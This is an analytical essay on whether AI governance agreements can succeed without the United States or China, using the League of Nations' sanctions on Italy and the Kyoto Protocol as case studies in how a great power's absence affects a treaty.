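# International AI agreements without the United States or China, judged against past treaties that great powers refused

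## When a missing state decides whether an agreement works

An international agreement binds only the states that accept it. A government can refuse to sign a treaty, sign it but never ratify it (give the formal consent that makes it binding), or usually leave later. Powerful states have done all three. The United States never joined the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace. It signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases but never ratified it, and it has withdrawn from the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines or the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences.

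Governments that want common rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same difficulty, because a few firms in the United States and China build the most capable systems. If one or both of those states stay out, the others have to decide whether an agreement is still worth making. On the usual reading of past treaties, the landmine ban, the Court and the Paris Agreement worked although great powers refused them, while similar refusals crippled the League and Kyoto. Some of that sorting may be wrong. But if even part of it is right, the size of the missing state cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States refused treaties in both groups.

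A great power's refusal may not always hurt an agreement. Margarita Petrova, a political scientist, studied the landmine ban and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed. She argues that some international norms take off because great powers oppose them, when campaigners and a group of leading states set out to establish the norm. Scholars usually hold that new norms arise either with great-power backing or in spite of great-power opposition. Her argument concerns how a norm spreads in its early years. A norm can spread quickly among states that had little to give up, so speed alone is weak evidence of how much of the forbidden activity stopped.

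### Pivotal in law and pivotal in practice

Here, a regime is a set of international rules on one subject, together with the bodies that run them. An absent state, which lawyers call a "non-party", is one that never joined a regime or has left it.

A pivotal state is one without which a regime cannot reach its main goal, whatever the other members do. Scholars of international norms use "critical state" in much the same sense, for a state whose refusal compromises the norm's substantive goal. Which states are critical depends on the subject. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain, both producers, came much closer to being critical, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the ban probably helped to bring in others. A state can also influence who joins through its moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela when it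 backed the same treaty, but that influence is better treated separately from whether the goal is within reach.

A state can also be pivotal in a purely legal sense. Many treaties bind nobody until a set number of states, or states with a set share of the activity, have ratified. If the rest cannot meet this entry-into-force threshold without a particular state, that state can keep the treaty from taking effect. It need not be the state whose participation matters most to the treaty's results. Once the United States had declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Russia's ratification became essential, as the economist Scott Barrett (2006) points out in *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods*. Russia ratified and the protocol took effect, but Barrett expected that, without the United States, it would fail to lower the concentration of greenhouse gases materially. Drafters can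 deal with a legal veto by setting a lower threshold, but doing so does not reduce emissions.

### What absence costs

How much a state's absence harms an agreement's goal depends on the kind of good the agreement is meant to supply. Most of these are public goods, such as clean air, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying them and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Every country would like such goods to exist but would prefer that others supplied them. Within a country, the government solves this problem by taxing and fining people, but no world government can do the same to states. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by how much cooperation is needed to supply them, and four of its categories are directly relevant to agreements that lack a major state.

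With summed effort, the result depends only on the total. If several households share one heating bill and one refuses to turn its thermostat down, the others still save money, but less. Greenhouse gases and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer work this way, because a ton has the same effect wherever it is emitted.

The cost of absence can be written as a formula. Let the absent state account for a share *s* of the harmful activity, so that the members account for 1 − *s*, and let the members cut their own activity by a fraction *c*. Some of what they give up will move to the absent state. Economists call this leakage, and Barrett describes the usual mechanism: countries that restrict pollution raise costs for their own industry, which hands an advantage to producers elsewhere. If *L* is the fraction of the cut that leaks away, the world total falls by

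*c*(1 − *s*)(1 − *L*).

Suppose the world emits 100 units, 40 from the absent state and 60 from the members. The members halve their emissions, a cut of 30 units. A fifth of that cut, 6 units, reappears as extra emissions in the absent state, which is called leakage, so the world total falls by only 24. If the absent state had joined and also halved its emissions, the total would have fallen by 50. The difference of 26 units consists of the 20 that the absent state didn't cut and the 6 from leakage.

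The formula also gives a ceiling on what the members can achieve alone. Even if they stopped the activity altogether (*c* = 1), the total would fall by at most (1 − *s*)(1 − *L*), which is 48 units in the example. They could cut the total by a fifth on their own, but the absent state is pivotal in practice if the goal is to halve it. Whether a state is pivotal therefore depends on how ambitious the goal is as well as on the state's share.

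Treating *c* as fixed is too simple, because states watch each other before they commit. After the United States refused Kyoto, Australia also stayed out and Canada hesitated before ratifying. Barrett links Canada's hesitation to the decision of the United States, its neighbor and largest trading partner. A large state's absence may therefore weaken an agreement by more than the loss of its own share and the leakage.

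A weakest-link good depends on the state that contributes least. If houses along a river share a flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch no matter how high the other owners have built. Barrett's clearest case is the eradication of a disease, which fails if the disease survives in a single country. Every state's cooperation is therefore necessary, including that of very small states. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, contrasts this with climate change, where Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their cooperation to matter.

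Smallpox was eradicated even though eradication is a weakest-link good, partly because the last country to hold out often has the most to gain from cooperating. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one can complete the eradication through its own effort and never have to pay for vaccination again. Barrett cites estimates that about $100 million of extra spending, over some ten years, saved the world around $1.35 billion a year. Foreign money and expertise could help the poor countries that lacked the means to eliminate the disease, but money is unlikely to win over a great power that refuses as a matter of policy.

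Goods at the other end of the range need a single best effort, which then serves everyone. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which American researchers developed with private American money and the whole world then used. If the country that gains most from a project would gain more than the entire cost, it may well go ahead alone, and the others' absence does no harm. If no single country gains that much but several do together, they have to pool their money, as European states did under the 1953 treaty that created the physics laboratory CERN. A country's absence then stops the project only if the remaining countries' gains no longer cover the cost, or if nobody else knows how to do the work.

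Mutual restraint, which the book describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do", is the category in which the effect of a state's absence is hardest to judge. The effect depends more on the absent state's rivalries than on its share of the world's stockpile. A state that gives up a weapon it never expected to need loses little if a distant power keeps it, but a state that borders that power must either keep the weapon too or risk losing a war.

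Real treaties often mix these types. Barrett treats the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, both as summed effort and as a problem of restraint, in which each country would like the others to stop while it carries on. The case also shows that complying with a treaty can pay without achieving the treaty's goal. According to 1988 estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Barrett reproduces, the United States would have gained about 65 dollars for each dollar spent if it alone had made the cuts required by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on these chemicals. Acting alone would have slowed the damage for a time, with ozone depletion of 10.3 percent by 2050 instead of 15.7 percent. But by 2100 depletion would have reached 49 percent, compared with 50 percent with no controls and 1.2 percent with the full treaty.

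Members that gain from complying by themselves can keep an agreement going without the absent state, but they have less leverage to make it join. A threat to abandon the agreement unless it joins works only if they would be willing to carry it out. Barrett observes that the other countries went on with Kyoto after the United States refused to join.

Members can sometimes design a treaty so that a state gains less by staying out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in the substances it controlled, and after 1990 it also paid developing countries the extra cost of complying. This made staying out more expensive and joining cheaper, so producers had less reason to move to non-member countries. With oil tankers, states spent decades trying to limit how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, which nobody could check. In the 1970s they instead required separate tanks for oil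 and ballast water. Ports could turn away ships without them, and as more ports did so, older-style tankers became harder to employ wherever they were registered. Anomaly doubts that design explains as much as Barrett suggests, arguing that states could afford a strict treaty on CFCs, which had cheap and effective substitutes, but not on fossil fuels, which had none. This explanation seems right, if incomplete, and is a reason not to copy Montreal's penalties in a field where compliance costs far more.

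### Does cooperation need a leader?

An older, broader debate is about whether states can sustain cooperation at all without one dominant state, a hegemon, to organize it and bear much of the cost. Hegemonic stability theory, developed in the 1970s, held that they cannot. It generalized from two periods of unusually open trade and currency exchange, under British dominance in the late nineteenth century and American dominance in the middle of the twentieth. The economist Charles Kindleberger wrote in 1973 that the world economy needed "a stabilizer—one stabilizer". Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, applied the idea to six periods and argued that free trade requires a hegemon to create and maintain it. If the theory were true in general, an agreement without the strongest state would have poor prospects from the start.

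Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, regard the theory as largely discredited. They report mixed results from tests on trade and a contested record on war and peace. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, describes how critics challenged the theory's premises about free trade, public goods and "privileged groups". In Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, a privileged group is one small or unequal enough to supply a public good despite the temptation to free-ride. The premise about public goods is perhaps the weakest of the three, because countries that refuse the rules of a trade agreement can lose its benefits.

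The best-known reply is Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Both players cheat if the game is played only once, but they may cooperate if it is repeated, because a player who cheats today can expect retaliation later, and that loss may outweigh the gain if the player cares enough about the future. Keohane adds that a few strong states can do much of what a hegemon does, because they are few enough to monitor each other and each can cooperate on the condition that the others do. He also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. A state that leaves a working institution may therefore do less damage than one that was absent when the others tried to build it.

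Stone and colleagues cite several formal models, including Duncan Snidal's from 1985, in which collective action does not need a hegemon and may even be hindered by one. In their own model, a very large leading state forms a small coalition whose members contribute heavily. As the leading state weakens, more states generally join, but members contribute less.

These replies are persuasive against the claim that cooperation needs exactly one leader, but they fit less well where a great power refuses to take part. Keohane was writing about a United States that had lost some of its lead but still belonged to the main economic institutions, and his small group of strong states, the advanced industrial countries, included it. In Stone and colleagues' model, the largest state moves first and picks the coalition. Unlike a weakened leader inside a regime, a great power that stays out contributes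 nothing and doesn't have to follow the rules, and it may also host whatever the members restrict. A small group can do a leader's organizing work if its members together account for enough of the activity the agreement covers.

For any agreement that a great power has refused, then, four questions matter most.

1. *What share did the absent state hold?* The relevant share is of the activity that the agreement tries to control, which may be very different from the state's share of world population or income. It can also change a good deal over the life of a treaty.

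2. *Do members gain from complying without it?* If they do, the regime can last. If each member's restraint pays only when the absent state holds back too, the others have a standing reason to leave.

3. *Can the activity move to it?* A chemical plant can relocate to a country without controls. A government's promise not to lay mines along its own border gives nobody a reason to lay them somewhere else.

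4. *Did it tolerate, copy or attack the regime?* A state may refuse a treaty and leave the members in peace, or follow much of it in practice while rejecting the legal duty. It may also put pressure on the members to drop it. Hostility of this kind can be quite rational: as Keohane notes, outsiders may suffer when others form a regime, and some regimes, such as cartels and alliances, exist in order to impose costs on them.

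## The League of Nations without the United States

The League of Nations opened in January 1920 without the United States, although President Woodrow Wilson had done the most to create it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the American refusal fifth among the worst decisions in US foreign policy. But the refusal may not explain why the League failed to stop the aggression of the 1930s, because Britain and France, its leading members, had strong means of their own and often chose not to use them.

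### What members promised, and why the Senate refused

The most important promises in the Covenant, the League's founding treaty (1919), are in Articles 10 and 16. Under Article 10, members promised to respect each other's territory and independence and to protect them against outside aggression. The Council, a small body of the great powers and some elected members, would advise on how to do this. Under Article 16, if a member went to war without first trying the Covenant's procedures for settling disputes, the others had to treat this as an act of war against all of them and immediately cut off trade and finance with it. The Council could recommend military force but not require it. In 1921 the Assembly, in which every member had a vote, adopted guidelines that let members apply the economic pressure in stages.

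Two-thirds of the US senators voting must support a treaty for it to pass. Opponents objected above all to Article 10, which they thought gave the country's war powers to the League's Council (Roads to the Great War, 2023). One group, the "Irreconcilables", rejected membership on any terms. The "Reservationists", led by Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would accept it with fourteen reservations. One reservation denied any duty under Article 10 unless Congress agreed to act in the particular case.

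On 19 November 1919 the Senate defeated the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39. Wilson had urged Democrats to oppose any version with reservations, according to Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?*, and the Irreconcilables voted with them. The Senate then rejected the treaty without reservations by 53 to 38. On 19 March 1920 it voted again on a version with reservations, with 49 senators in favor and 35 against, as findingDulcinea reports. That was seven votes short of the 56 needed for a two-thirds majority.

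A clear majority was therefore willing to join on something like Lodge's terms. This affects any guess about what American membership would have changed, because under those terms the United States would have kept the right to stay out of each dispute as it arose.

### Work that went on without the United States

The League's technical work suffered much less from the American absence. Its Health Organisation collected and circulated reports of epidemics, and the Rockefeller Foundation, a private American charity, paid for much of this work. Fridtjof Nansen, a Norwegian explorer who became the League's High Commissioner for refugees in 1921, introduced an identity document for people who had lost their nationality, which about fifty governments eventually recognized. In 1934 the United States also joined the International Labour Organization, which was linked to the League.

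Most of these services didn't depend on any one state. A refugee benefits from papers that fifty governments accept even if another government refuses them, and a port can use a plague warning even if some other ports don't send any. Canada's delegate told the Assembly in September 1935 that people sometimes paid too much attention to the League's political failures and too little to its social, economic and humanitarian successes.

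Much of this work outlived the League, which dissolved itself in 1946. The World Health Organization took over the health work, and the UN High Commissioner for Refugees took up Nansen's task after several interim bodies. The International Court of Justice replaced the League-era court. The founders of the United Nations changed the political institutions far more. They gave the United States and four other great powers permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council, and the US Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. The veto made membership safe for those five states, but it also prevented the Council from taking enforcement action against any of them.

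### Manchuria, with American help

The League's political work faced its first severe test in September 1931, when Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The United States cooperated closely for a non-member. Its consul in Geneva, Prentiss Gilbert, sat with the Council that October while it discussed the dispute, and an American general served on the commission the League sent to investigate. In January 1932 the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, announced that his country would not recognize gains made by force, and the League's Assembly adopted much the same policy in March. Japan kept Manchuria and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League.

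Some critics of the League blame its voting rule rather than the absence of the United States. Article 5, which *The Aims of the League of Nations, as shown in the Covenant* quotes, required the agreement of all members represented at a meeting. In October 1931 thirteen members of the Council voted for Japan to withdraw its troops by a fixed date. Japan alone voted against, so the resolution had no legal force. Japan's vote would have had the same effect if the United States had held a seat on the Council.

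However, the United States cooperated only through diplomacy. President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions, and Britain did not want to impose them either. The Manchurian crisis is therefore weak evidence about what full American support could have achieved, but it shows that diplomatic support did not make up for the members' reluctance to act.

### The sanctions on Italy

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 is a better test, because this time the members imposed sanctions. Fifty of the 54 members present in the Assembly endorsed the finding that Italy had broken the Covenant, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. The need for unanimity did not block the sanctions, because governments agreed on them in a special committee, which Poland's delegate described as a conference of sovereign governments, and each then put them into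 its own law.

The Government of Canada's *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936) reprints the decisions and the minutes. League members stopped selling arms to Italy and lifted their bans on selling them to Ethiopia. They cut off loans and credit to Italy and refused all Italian goods except gold and silver. They also stopped exporting to Italy certain items useful in war: transport animals, rubber, aluminium and its ores, iron ore, scrap iron, tin, and metals such as nickel, chromium and tungsten. The main economic measures took effect on 18 November.

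The embargo list left out oil, coal, steel and copper because members had limited it to goods whose supply they together largely controlled. On 2 November Spain's delegate objected that withholding iron ore was pointless while Italy could buy all the iron and steel it wanted. The French delegate, Coulondre, replied that an embargo on iron, steel and oil would not work because non-members could also sell them, whereas the ban on ore at least forced Italy to buy more expensive steel. Winston Churchill later ridiculed the list for including aluminium, which he said was almost the only metal Italy produced beyond its own needs (quoted in TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*).

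Canada's delegate, Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the embargo. The committee agreed on 6 November, but only "as soon as the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised". Coulondre had explained that this meant waiting for non-members, one of which controlled a considerable part of the world's oil. The Soviet and Romanian delegates, whose countries exported oil, agreed with him. Chile's delegate predicted leakage, which he thought would benefit non-members. Belgium's delegate worried that announcing an embargo without a date would give Italy time to stockpile.

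### Could an oil embargo have worked?

In January 1936 the committee put the question to experts from eleven governments. They reported on 12 February that Italy had used roughly 3.5 million tons of oil in 1935, and that its stocks, together with oil already at sea, would last three to three and a half months.

The experts concluded that an oil embargo by all the members would be effective if the United States limited its oil exports to Italy to their normal pre-1935 level. If the members acted alone, the embargo would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy. Italy's own tankers could carry about half the oil it needed from the Gulf of Mexico, and it could hire foreign ships for the rest, with more trouble and at greater cost.

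This finding is the best evidence that American absence was decisive, although the United States had supplied a small share of Italy's oil, averaging 6.6 percent from 1931 to 1934. The experts noted a very large increase in recent months but did not calculate the new share. US figures in Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia*, part of the British parliamentary record, put exports to Italy at 249,944 barrels in August 1935, up from 54,471 a year earlier, and at 169,236 in September, up from 102,442. At about seven barrels to the ton, the August shipments equal roughly 11 percent of Italy's average monthly purchases in 1935, and the September shipments about 8 percent. These are rough estimates for single months, and the share may have been higher later in the year.

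American firms' capacity to supply Italy with oil mattered more than their past sales. They had far more oil available for export than Italy was likely to need, and the United States produced more than half of the world's oil in 1935, according to Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023). When the restricted good is easy to ship, an absent state's spare capacity indicates its importance better than its past share of the trade does. Any embargo on AI chips would raise the same issue.

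Later research broadly supports the experts. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, a 1997 working paper by Ristuccia, estimated Italy's demand for crude oil and the effect an embargo would have had. The result depended on how "peacetime" American supply was defined. If the United States had supplied only its monthly average since 1930, about 2,000 tons of crude, Italian industrial production would have fallen by about 80 percent. With supply at the level of the highest single month, about 11,400 tons, Italy could have kept production going by raising the domestic price of oil. The exact numbers are not very reliable, since the model also implies that Italy would have wanted no crude oil at all in June 1936. Crude was also only a small part of the oil Italy bought, most of which was fuel oil.

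Ristuccia's revised article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), also covers fuel oil and residues, and it is more favorable to the League. It concludes that an embargo by the members could have succeeded if the United States had simply held its exports of each product to peacetime levels. In both versions, Ristuccia finds that Italian industry would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany, which had left the League, kept supplying it.

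By these findings, the United States would have had to hold back some of its trade, which it could have done without joining the League. Its government was partly willing. It had banned arms sales to both sides and asked American firms not to expand their oil sales, but it had no legal power to compel them. Congress renewed the neutrality law at the end of February 1936 without extending it to oil.

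Even a full oil embargo might not have stopped the army in the field. The experts estimated Italian consumption in the war zone at 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month. Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tons in stock at the end of 1935, enough to supply its troops for about two years if it gave them priority. Benito Mussolini, the Italian dictator, reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that such sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, but the figures make that hard to believe. An embargo would have had to work by damaging Italy's economy, which would have taken months.

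### What the members held back

The League's members were partly responsible for losing those months. By the experts' estimate, an embargo that began with the other sanctions in November could have taken full effect by early March. One that began when the experts reported would not have taken full effect until the second half of May, after Italian troops had entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May. The League ended the sanctions that July.

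Ristuccia blames the League's failure largely on Britain and France, which wanted to keep both the League and Italy as counterweights to Nazi Germany. In December 1935 their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, drew up a settlement that would have given Italy large parts of Ethiopia and economic control over much of the rest. Ethiopia would have received an outlet to the sea. The plan leaked, public outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign, and the governments dropped it. It is difficult to attribute the offer to a lack of American support, since it rewarded the state that Britain and France were supposed to be punishing.

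Britain and France did little better on oil. Anthony Eden, who succeeded Hoare, proposed an oil embargo on 2 March 1936, but opposition in both the British and French cabinets blocked it. French petrol exports to Italy had jumped the previous November, according to Press Association's *Why France Opposes Oil Sanctions*, while the French delegate in Geneva was insisting that members wait for the United States. Venezuela, one of the two largest oil exporters along with the United States, belonged to the League but was not applying its trade sanctions. *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* reports that the experts deleted a reference to this after the Venezuelan representative objected.

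Britain and France could also have closed the Suez Canal, through which Italy sent troops and supplies to East Africa. The British Admiralty thought that blockading Italy and closing the canal would force it to give in, according to a historian whom Ristuccia quotes. Neither measure depended on American oil companies. The two governments ruled them out because they feared this might lead to war with Italy and drive Mussolini towards Hitler.

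American absence may have contributed to that fear, which is perhaps the best argument against blaming the members alone. In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to defend France against a German attack, but the British promise depended on the American one, and both lapsed when the Senate did not ratify. With that guarantee, France would have needed Italy less. The League and the United States were also each waiting for the other to act. In February 1936 the *Daily Herald*, quoted in the New Zealand Herald (1936), argued that only swift action by the League would win American cooperation. Ristuccia thinks Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join in if they had wanted to, though he presents this as a personal opinion.

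The United States was a pivotal state for an oil embargo, because the League's members had good reason to doubt that they could cut off Italy's oil by themselves. But its absence explains much less of the League's failure to protect Ethiopia. The members could have closed the Suez Canal to Italy without American help, and American membership would not have removed their wish to keep Italy as a friend. Nor would it have guaranteed an oil embargo, since under Lodge's reservations Congress could still have refused. The members' unwillingness to act therefore seems the larger cause, though American absence made strong action riskier for them and inaction easier to defend.

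## The Kyoto Protocol without the United States and with no limit on China

The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, put binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial states only. Article 3 of the United Nations' *Kyoto Protocol* committed those states to bringing their combined emissions at least 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, over 2008 to 2012. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, a page from the secretariat of the UN climate convention, lists each state's target, including cuts of 8 percent for the fifteen states then in the European Union, 7 percent for the United States, and 6 percent for Japan and Canada. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 percent more.

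A state could meet its target by cutting emissions at home, buying unused allowances from another state with a target, or paying for projects abroad. The largest scheme for such projects, the Clean Development Mechanism, gave credits for emission cuts in developing countries.

China joined the protocol in 2002 and stayed in it, but like India and every other developing country, it had no emissions target. The United States was not a party, so neither country had to limit its emissions under the protocol. Together they produced about 41 percent of the world's carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels in 2005, in nearly equal parts. By 2012 they produced about 43 percent, with China's share up to roughly 28 percent and the American share down to 15 percent.

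### The Senate's condition

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It advised the president not to sign any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set limits for industrial states without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The resolution was not binding, but the president would need the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty.

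The negotiators could hardly meet the first condition, because governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the talks would add no new commitments for developing countries. Those countries pointed out that rich states had caused most of the problem, and in 1997 China emitted about a seventh as much CO2 per person as the United States. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the exemption of China and India and the cost to the United States.

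### What Russia's ratification cost

The protocol could still take effect without the United States. According to the United Nations treaty record, 55 states had to ratify it, including industrial states that had produced at least 55 percent of all industrial states' CO2 emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 percent of that total, Russia 17.4 percent and Japan 8.5 percent.

The industrial states other than the United States accounted for 63.9 percent of all industrial states' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The protocol needed 55 percent to take effect, so the American refusal could not block it alone. Russia had a veto, because its refusal as well would have left only 46.5 percent. Japan nearly had one too, because its refusal instead of Russia's would have left 55.4 percent, and the loss of one small ally such as Australia, with 2.1 percent, would then have brought the total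 below the threshold.

These states gained from their position. At Bonn in July 2001, governments agreed that countries could count some of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests toward their targets, up to a ceiling for each country. Japan's ceiling was 13 million tons of carbon a year, about 3.8 percent of its 1990 emissions and nearly two-thirds of the 6 percent cut it had promised. Canada's was 12 million tons. Russia's was 17.6 million, which governments raised to 33 million at Marrakesh that November. The thirty-nine decisions they took at Marrakesh also supplied the missing rules for carrying out the protocol, which, according to the United Nations, led to the ratifications that followed.

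Russia waited another three years to ratify the protocol. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

In return, the other members got a treaty in force but hardly any emission cuts. Russia's emissions had fallen by roughly a third since 1990, so it could meet its target, the 1990 level, without further cuts. The United States had been the most likely large buyer of Russia's spare allowances, so its refusal made ratification less attractive to Russia just when the other members most needed Russia to ratify.

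### Compliance and hot air

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol complied, at least on paper, according to the final figures in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1 percent of the yearly emissions under the caps, and all nine covered it with allowances or credits from elsewhere.

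As a group, the members beat their target by 2.4 billion tons of CO2 equivalent a year, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. But Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tons of this to "hot air", meaning allowances that Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries received for emissions that had already stopped. The targets used 1990 as their starting point, and these countries' industry had collapsed in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed.

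As a rough guide to the effect of American membership, Shishlov and colleagues estimate that including the United States and Canada would have reduced the surplus by a net 1 billion tons a year, to 1.4 billion. The United States could therefore, in principle, have joined, made no cuts at home and complied by buying other countries' hot air. Without the hot air, the group including the United States and Canada would have fallen about 0.8 billion tons a year short and would have had to make real cuts. The recession that began in 2008 also lowered emissions, so these figures make the targets look somewhat easier to meet than they would otherwise have been.

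### Did the targets reduce emissions at home?

A country can meet a target it would have met anyway. To find out whether the protocol made a difference, researchers have to estimate what members would have emitted without it, and they disagree.

*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) finds that a binding target lowered a country's domestic CO2 emissions by about 7 percent. A working paper of the same title (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) explains the method more fully. It covers 40 countries that account for more than 80 percent of world emissions and compares each country's average for 1997 to 2000 with its average for 2004 to 2007.

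Governments chose whether to accept targets, and those that already expected low emissions may have been the most willing. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership in the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would have Kyoto commitments. States that favor multilateral treaties tended to join both, and joining a criminal court should not affect a country's emissions.

This method is ingenious but may not be quite enough, because the states outside the court included China, India, Indonesia and Turkey, whose emissions were growing quickly for reasons unrelated to either treaty. Controls for income and population may not remove that difference.

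Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, find very little evidence that the protocol reduced emissions. They argue that emissions in countries with and without targets were already moving apart before 1997, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the protocol's effect. They instead compared each of 15 Western countries with targets to a "synthetic" twin, a mix of places without targets, weighted so that its emissions tracked the country's before ratification. If the country's emissions then fell below its twin's, the protocol might be the reason. They made one set of twins from richer developing countries and another from US states. To rule out chance, they ran the same test on places without targets and counted a result as significant only if it was more extreme than all 19 of those results.

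*Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler 2015), an earlier version of the paper, gives results for each country. No country's emissions were significantly lower than those of its developing-country twin. Only Belgium's were significantly lower than those of its US-state twin, by 12 percent and only in 2005. Canada's emissions ranged from 5 percent below those of its US-state twin to 13 percent above.

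Some of these estimates are hard to believe. Norway's emissions in 2010 come out 77 percent higher than its twin's, which probably reflects a poor match more than anything Norway did. The US states are also an awkward comparison for the last few years, because recession and cheap shale gas were lowering American emissions without a treaty. The data stop in 2010, two years before the first period ended. A researcher who also found no effect told Climate Foresight in *No, it wasn't successful* that with such methods "you will always be comparing apples with pears".

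Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a generalized form of the synthetic method, which estimates one average effect for all the countries with targets, and found emissions about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the protocol. This result may conflict less with Almer and Winkler's than it seems to. Even before ratification, the emissions of Almer and Winkler's twins differed from those of the real countries by 2 to 19 percent, so a 7 percent fall in one country could easily go unnoticed, while it might show up in an average over many countries. However, most of their estimates put emissions above the twins', whereas a small, hidden reduction should tend to put them below. A cut of several percent is plausible, but the evidence is far from establishing it.

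### Emissions that moved abroad

Cuts in a member's domestic emissions help the climate less if it starts importing goods it used to make. Aichele and Felbermayr tested for this using the carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from producing everything a country consumes or invests in, wherever it was made. A country's footprint can differ greatly from its domestic emissions. In 2007, the CO2 embodied in Switzerland's net imports equaled almost 156 percent of its domestic emissions, while China's net exports accounted for 30 percent of China's domestic emissions.

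They found that targets had not lowered footprints. Imported emissions had instead risen by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones (17 in the working paper), and they concluded that the protocol had "at best no effect on world-wide emissions". This finding is uncertain because China joined the WTO in December 2001, just before most members ratified Kyoto in 2002. Trade accounted for about 9 percent of the emissions in their sample until 2002 and 15 percent by 2007, and much of that growth would surely have happened without a climate treaty.

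Their second paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015), separates the two causes better because it examines trade between pairs of countries in each industry. It finds that a country with a target imported about 8 percent more embodied carbon from countries without one than it otherwise would have. The method controls for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year. In an earlier version (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), the imported goods were also about 3 percent more carbon-intensive, and the evidence of leakage was robust in at least five of twelve industries, including basic metals and paper. The wood and textile industries seemed unaffected.

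Even this result "remain[s] controversial", according to *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Misch and Wingender (2021). They cite critics who say that the channel is unclear, and that the effects of a treaty applying to whole countries are hard to tell apart from other economic shocks. Misch and Wingender instead studied energy prices in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. When an industry's energy price rose by 10 percent, its emissions fell by about 5 percent and the carbon in its exports by about 3 percent, but the carbon in imports hardly changed. On this evidence, leakage happens mainly because foreign customers buy elsewhere. Misch and Wingender too conclude that leakage can be significant, and perhaps larger than earlier estimates suggest.

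Most economic models predicted that leakage would undo between 5 and 40 percent of Kyoto's emissions cuts, and one predicted 130 percent, which would have meant that the treaty increased world emissions. Later estimates based on trade flows suggest that Kyoto shifted about 88 million tons of CO2 a year between 2002 and 2009. Countries with targets emitted around 8 billion tons a year in that period. If the protocol cut this by 7 percent, or some 600 million tons, leakage cancelled about a seventh of the cut. This calculation combines estimates from different methods and is only a rough guide to scale, but it suggests that leakage did not cancel the whole cut, provided that the domestic reductions were real.

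### Canada's exit and the second period

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would leave the protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars and that a treaty that did not cover the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

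The protocol's penalty could not prevent states from leaving. A state that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. This mattered only to a state that intended to accept another target. Kyoto also had no trade restrictions like those of the Montreal Protocol to deter states from leaving.

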